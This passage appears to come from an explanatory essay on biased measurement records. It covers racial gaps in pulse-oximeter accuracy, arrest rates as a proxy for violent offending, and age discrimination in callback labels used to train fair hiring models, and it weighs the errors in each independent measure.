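A recent study of sleep apnoea, a disorder in which breathing repeatedly stops or weakens during sleep, comes closer to comparing miss rates. According to Healthcare in Europe's *Pulse oximetry may miss sleep apnea in Black patients* (2026), researchers at the American hospital group Mass General Brigham first identified breathing events from airflow. Scoring based on oxygen readings then picked up roughly 20 per cent fewer of these events in Black participants than in white ones. Some of this gap could reflect a real difference in oxygen levels rather than measurement error,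 if Black participants' oxygen fell less during the events. The Patient Safety Network, an American government website, describes a Johns Hopkins Health System study in which Asian and Hispanic patients, as well as Black patients, were more likely to have inaccurate oxygen readings.

With enough arterial samples, researchers can correct the estimated rate of low oxygen in each group, but correcting an individual's reading is much harder. In Michigan, arterial saturation was 88 per cent or higher for 661 of the 749 adequate oximeter readings from Black patients, so lowering every Black patient's reading by a fixed amount would lead doctors to give some of them oxygen they did not need. Race is also only a rough guide to skin pigmentation, which affects the device. A patient with a doubtful reading needs a blood test or a better oximeter.

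Better oximeters depend partly on the US medical device regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). In 2013, it recommended that manufacturers test oximeters on people with a range of skin tones. Sleep Review, a trade magazine, reports that only 25 per cent of the FDA's clearance summaries since 2016 contain any of 17 search terms for race, ethnicity or skin colour, up from 4.1 per cent before the recommendation.

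The FDA proposed more demanding tests in January 2025, in *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (2025). The document was still a draft in April 2026, and its recommendations would not be binding even if the FDA finalised it. The FDA recommends studies with more participants, in which researchers classify skin tone both by eye, against a colour chart, and by calculation from a measurement. Devices that perform comparably across skin tones could carry a prominent label. According to Healthcare Dive, the FDA also encourages manufacturers to retest devices already on the market. The draft excludes "general wellness" oximeters, including many that pharmacies and websites sell. Medical Brief's *Shortcomings of new FDA pulse oximetry guidelines* reports on a commentary by Lipnick and colleagues, who welcome the draft but warn that it could have unintended negative consequences unless it is refined.

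Pennic (2026), in *Philips Earns FDA 510(k) Clearance for Next-Generation Reusable SpO₂ Clip Sensor*, reports an average error of 1.6 per cent across diverse skin tones for the new sensor. This average does not show whether the error is the same for light and dark skin.

### Arrests and violent offences

*On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues, 2021) found that police made an arrest in 56 per cent of the violent offences known to them when the offender was white and 42 per cent when the offender was Black. Critics of risk scores often assume that police arrest Black offenders more readily than white offenders, so that arrests exaggerate offending by Black people. There is ample evidence of this for drug and traffic offences.

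Fogliato and colleagues analysed about 3.5 million incidents from reports that police agencies in 16 American states sent to the FBI between 2007 and 2016. Each incident involved one victim and one offender, each recorded as Black or white. The reports record the offender's race whether or not the police made an arrest, and they depend partly on what victims told the police.

| Offence | Arrest rate, white offenders | Arrest rate, Black offenders |
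|---|---|---|
| Robbery | 36% | 19% |
| Aggravated assault | 62% | 44% |
| Simple assault | 57% | 43% |
| Murder and non-negligent manslaughter | 73% | 67% |
| Rape | 27% | 25% |

When arrests are used as the record of offending, they miss overall 44 per cent of offences by white offenders and 58 per cent of those by Black offenders. If both groups committed the same number of these offences, the white group would have a third more arrests. The COMPAS bounds assumed, for simplicity, that everyone who reoffended undetected was white, but for violent crime these figures suggest that undetected offending is at least as common among Black offenders.

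Most of the gap comes from differences between places. In Memphis, the police made an arrest in 26 per cent of simple assaults, and 89 per cent of the offenders were Black. In and around Nashville, the police made an arrest in 54 per cent, and 57 per cent of the offenders were Black. Within each area, the police arrested Black and white offenders at similar rates, but a gap of 15 percentage points appears when the two areas are combined. Detroit has the same effect on Michigan's figures.

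Fogliato and colleagues suggest two explanations for the low arrest rates in places with more Black offenders. The police may put less effort into solving crimes against Black victims, or residents who distrust the police may be less willing to help them. Either would be a serious problem for Black victims, even though it leads to fewer arrests of Black offenders.

The difference between places also makes the record hard to correct. Dividing each group's arrests by its overall arrest rate would create a gap within Memphis, where the police had treated the groups alike. Controlling for the circumstances of each crime does not solve the problem. In a regression with these controls, the odds of arrest were about 27 per cent higher for white offenders in robberies and 3 to 4 per cent higher in assaults, with no significant difference for rape or murder. But the estimates changed with the mix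 of cases, and for simple assaults and rapes of Black victims, the police seemed less likely to arrest white offenders.

The same errors affect individual risk scores. Suppose two people each have a 20 per cent chance of committing one simple assault. At local arrest rates, that means about a 5 per cent chance of arrest in Memphis and 11 per cent in Nashville, so a model trained on arrests could rate the person in Nashville as twice as dangerous. Police data can't fully correct this because they don't identify repeat offenders. Some people commit more than 100 crimes a year with a low chance of arrest for each, so a correction based on the average offence would misjudge them.

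### Callbacks for older job applicants

Neumark, Burn and Button sent 40,208 fictitious résumés to 13,371 job openings in retail sales, administration, cleaning and security in 11 American cities. Like the earlier experiment with white-sounding and Black-sounding names, theirs used comparable résumés to isolate one characteristic, in this case age. Applicants aged 49 to 51 had a callback rate 18 per cent lower than those aged 29 to 31, and for applicants aged 64 to 66 the rate was 35 per cent lower.

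Sariola, Button and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Fairness*, used about 39,000 of these résumés to test methods for training a fair hiring model. They combined the two older groups into one. Employers called back 14 per cent of these older applicants and 19 per cent of younger ones. Without age discrimination, the two rates should be equal, because age was the only systematic difference between the résumés. Researchers can therefore use the gap to work out how many labels need to change, but not which ones.

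To choose which callback labels to change, Sariola and colleagues trained a model to predict callbacks from age and the other features. They then changed the age on each résumé and noted how much the predicted chance of a callback changed. Using these estimates, they removed callbacks from younger applicants and gave the same number to older applicants until the callback rates matched. Across the whole dataset, this takes about 410 changes in each group, or 2 per cent of all labels.

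They compared this correction with a common method that equalises base rates, meaning the groups' callback rates in the training data. The method deletes randomly chosen older applicants who got no callback, but the remaining labels still contain the employers' biased decisions.

Each model selected the top 16 per cent of applicants. The researchers measured bias as the false positive rate for younger applicants minus the rate for older ones, so a positive gap means that unqualified younger applicants are more likely to get a callback than unqualified older ones. The table gives this gap in percentage points for a random forest.

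| Training data | Test labels | Original discrimination | Discrimination doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rates equalised | Original | −3.1 | −3.8 |
| Base rates equalised | Corrected | +4.2 | +13.3 |
| Labels corrected | Corrected | +1.7 | +4.9 |

Equalising base rates seemed to have overcorrected in favour of older applicants when the model was judged by the employers' decisions, but the same model still favoured younger applicants when judged by the corrected labels. The remaining gap for a neural network was 9.5 points, which the paper's abstract gives as roughly 10 per cent. Correcting the training labels as well reduced the random forest's gap by 60 per cent, from 4.2 to 1.7 points, but lowered its ability to rank applicants by about one percentage point.

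The researchers doubled the discrimination by deleting some of the older applicants who had received callbacks. The error in the measured gap more than doubled, from 7.3 to 17.1 points.

Ordinary hiring data also have selection bias, which the experiment had avoided. Sariola and colleagues added it by deleting résumés until 90 per cent of younger applicants and 10 per cent of older ones listed Spanish, a skill that made callbacks more likely. They again equalised the base rates. The neural network appeared biased against younger applicants on the original labels (a gap of −11 points) but was biased against older applicants on the corrected labels (+27 points). The random forest's gaps were −8 and +14.5 points. Correcting the training labels gave the smallest gap on the corrected test data, but the models still favoured younger applicants when the imbalance in Spanish was greatest.

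The experimental design allowed the researchers to remove the bias in the overall callback rates but not the errors in individual labels, since they could only estimate which decisions had depended on age. An employer with ordinary applications would not even know how many labels to change, because its older and younger applicants may differ in their qualifications.

### Errors in the independent measures

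The main objection to these comparisons is that each independent measure has its own observation model. Even when that measure is better than the record, researchers can mistake its errors for errors in the record.

The delay between measurements matters least for pulse oximeters. A patient's oxygen can change in the ten minutes between a reading and a blood sample, but there is no obvious reason for it to change differently in Black and White patients. Selection is a greater concern, because the data include only patients whose doctors ordered an arterial sample. If doctors waited until Black patients were sicker before ordering one, the data would overstate how often oximeters miss low oxygen in Black patients. That could change the size of the racial gap, but it would not easily explain the results of the sleep study, which identified breathing events from airflow.

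The objection is more serious for health needs, because a chronic condition is recorded only if a doctor diagnoses it. If doctors miss more illness in Black patients, the true gap in health is larger than Obermeyer and colleagues found. Blood tests do not require a diagnosis, but somebody has to order them, and people who rarely see a doctor may be tested only when they are already ill. Boeschoten and colleagues found signs of group bias in all eight of their health measures, including the count of chronic conditions. The conclusion that costs understate Black patients' needs is still well supported, because several measures agree. The 84 per cent improvement is less certain, since it relies on the count of conditions alone.

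In the hiring experiment, the researchers controlled the résumés, so the evidence of discrimination hardly depends on a second measurement. The corrected labels are much weaker evidence. The hiring models scored only about 0.58 to 0.59 at ranking applicants by their chance of a callback, where guessing would score 0.5. Résumé features that predict callbacks so poorly are unlikely to show reliably which callbacks depended on age. The published algorithm also gives callbacks to the older applicants with the smallest estimated effect of age, although by the paper's reasoning they should go to those with the largest. This may be a misprint.

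The same procedure corrected the training and test labels, which gives models trained on corrected labels an advantage in the comparison. The 10 per cent disparity and the 60 per cent improvement are therefore less certain than the difference in callback rates. Sariola and colleagues acknowledge that they had no independent measure of applicants' quality.

The objection is most serious for arrests, because the police produce both the record and the measure used to check it. Some agencies may not report incidents that do not lead to an arrest, which would make their arrest rates look too high. If these agencies mostly serve white areas, part of the racial gap in arrest rates comes from this underreporting. The reports also classify most Hispanic people as white. Some of the arrests may have been wrongful.

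The reports also leave out every offence that the police never heard about. In 2019, Americans reported only about two in five violent victimisations to the police, and reporting is generally more common when the victim is Black. Most violent crime involves people of the same race, so this difference could offset the gap in arrest rates. Suppose that the police learn of 36 per cent of violent offences by white people and 48 per cent of those by Black people. The chance that an offence leads to an arrest is then

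white offenders: 0.36 × 0.56 = 20 per cent

Black offenders: 0.48 × 0.42 = 20 per cent.

These reporting rates are invented, but other evidence suggests that the overall chances may be similar. In a national survey of crime victims, the racial mix of the offenders they describe roughly matches that of people arrested. The survey includes crimes that nobody reported to the police, but it depends on victims' memories and their willingness to answer. Agreement in the national averages also would not make arrests a reliable measure in any one place, because arrest rates differ so much between cities such as Memphis and Nashville.
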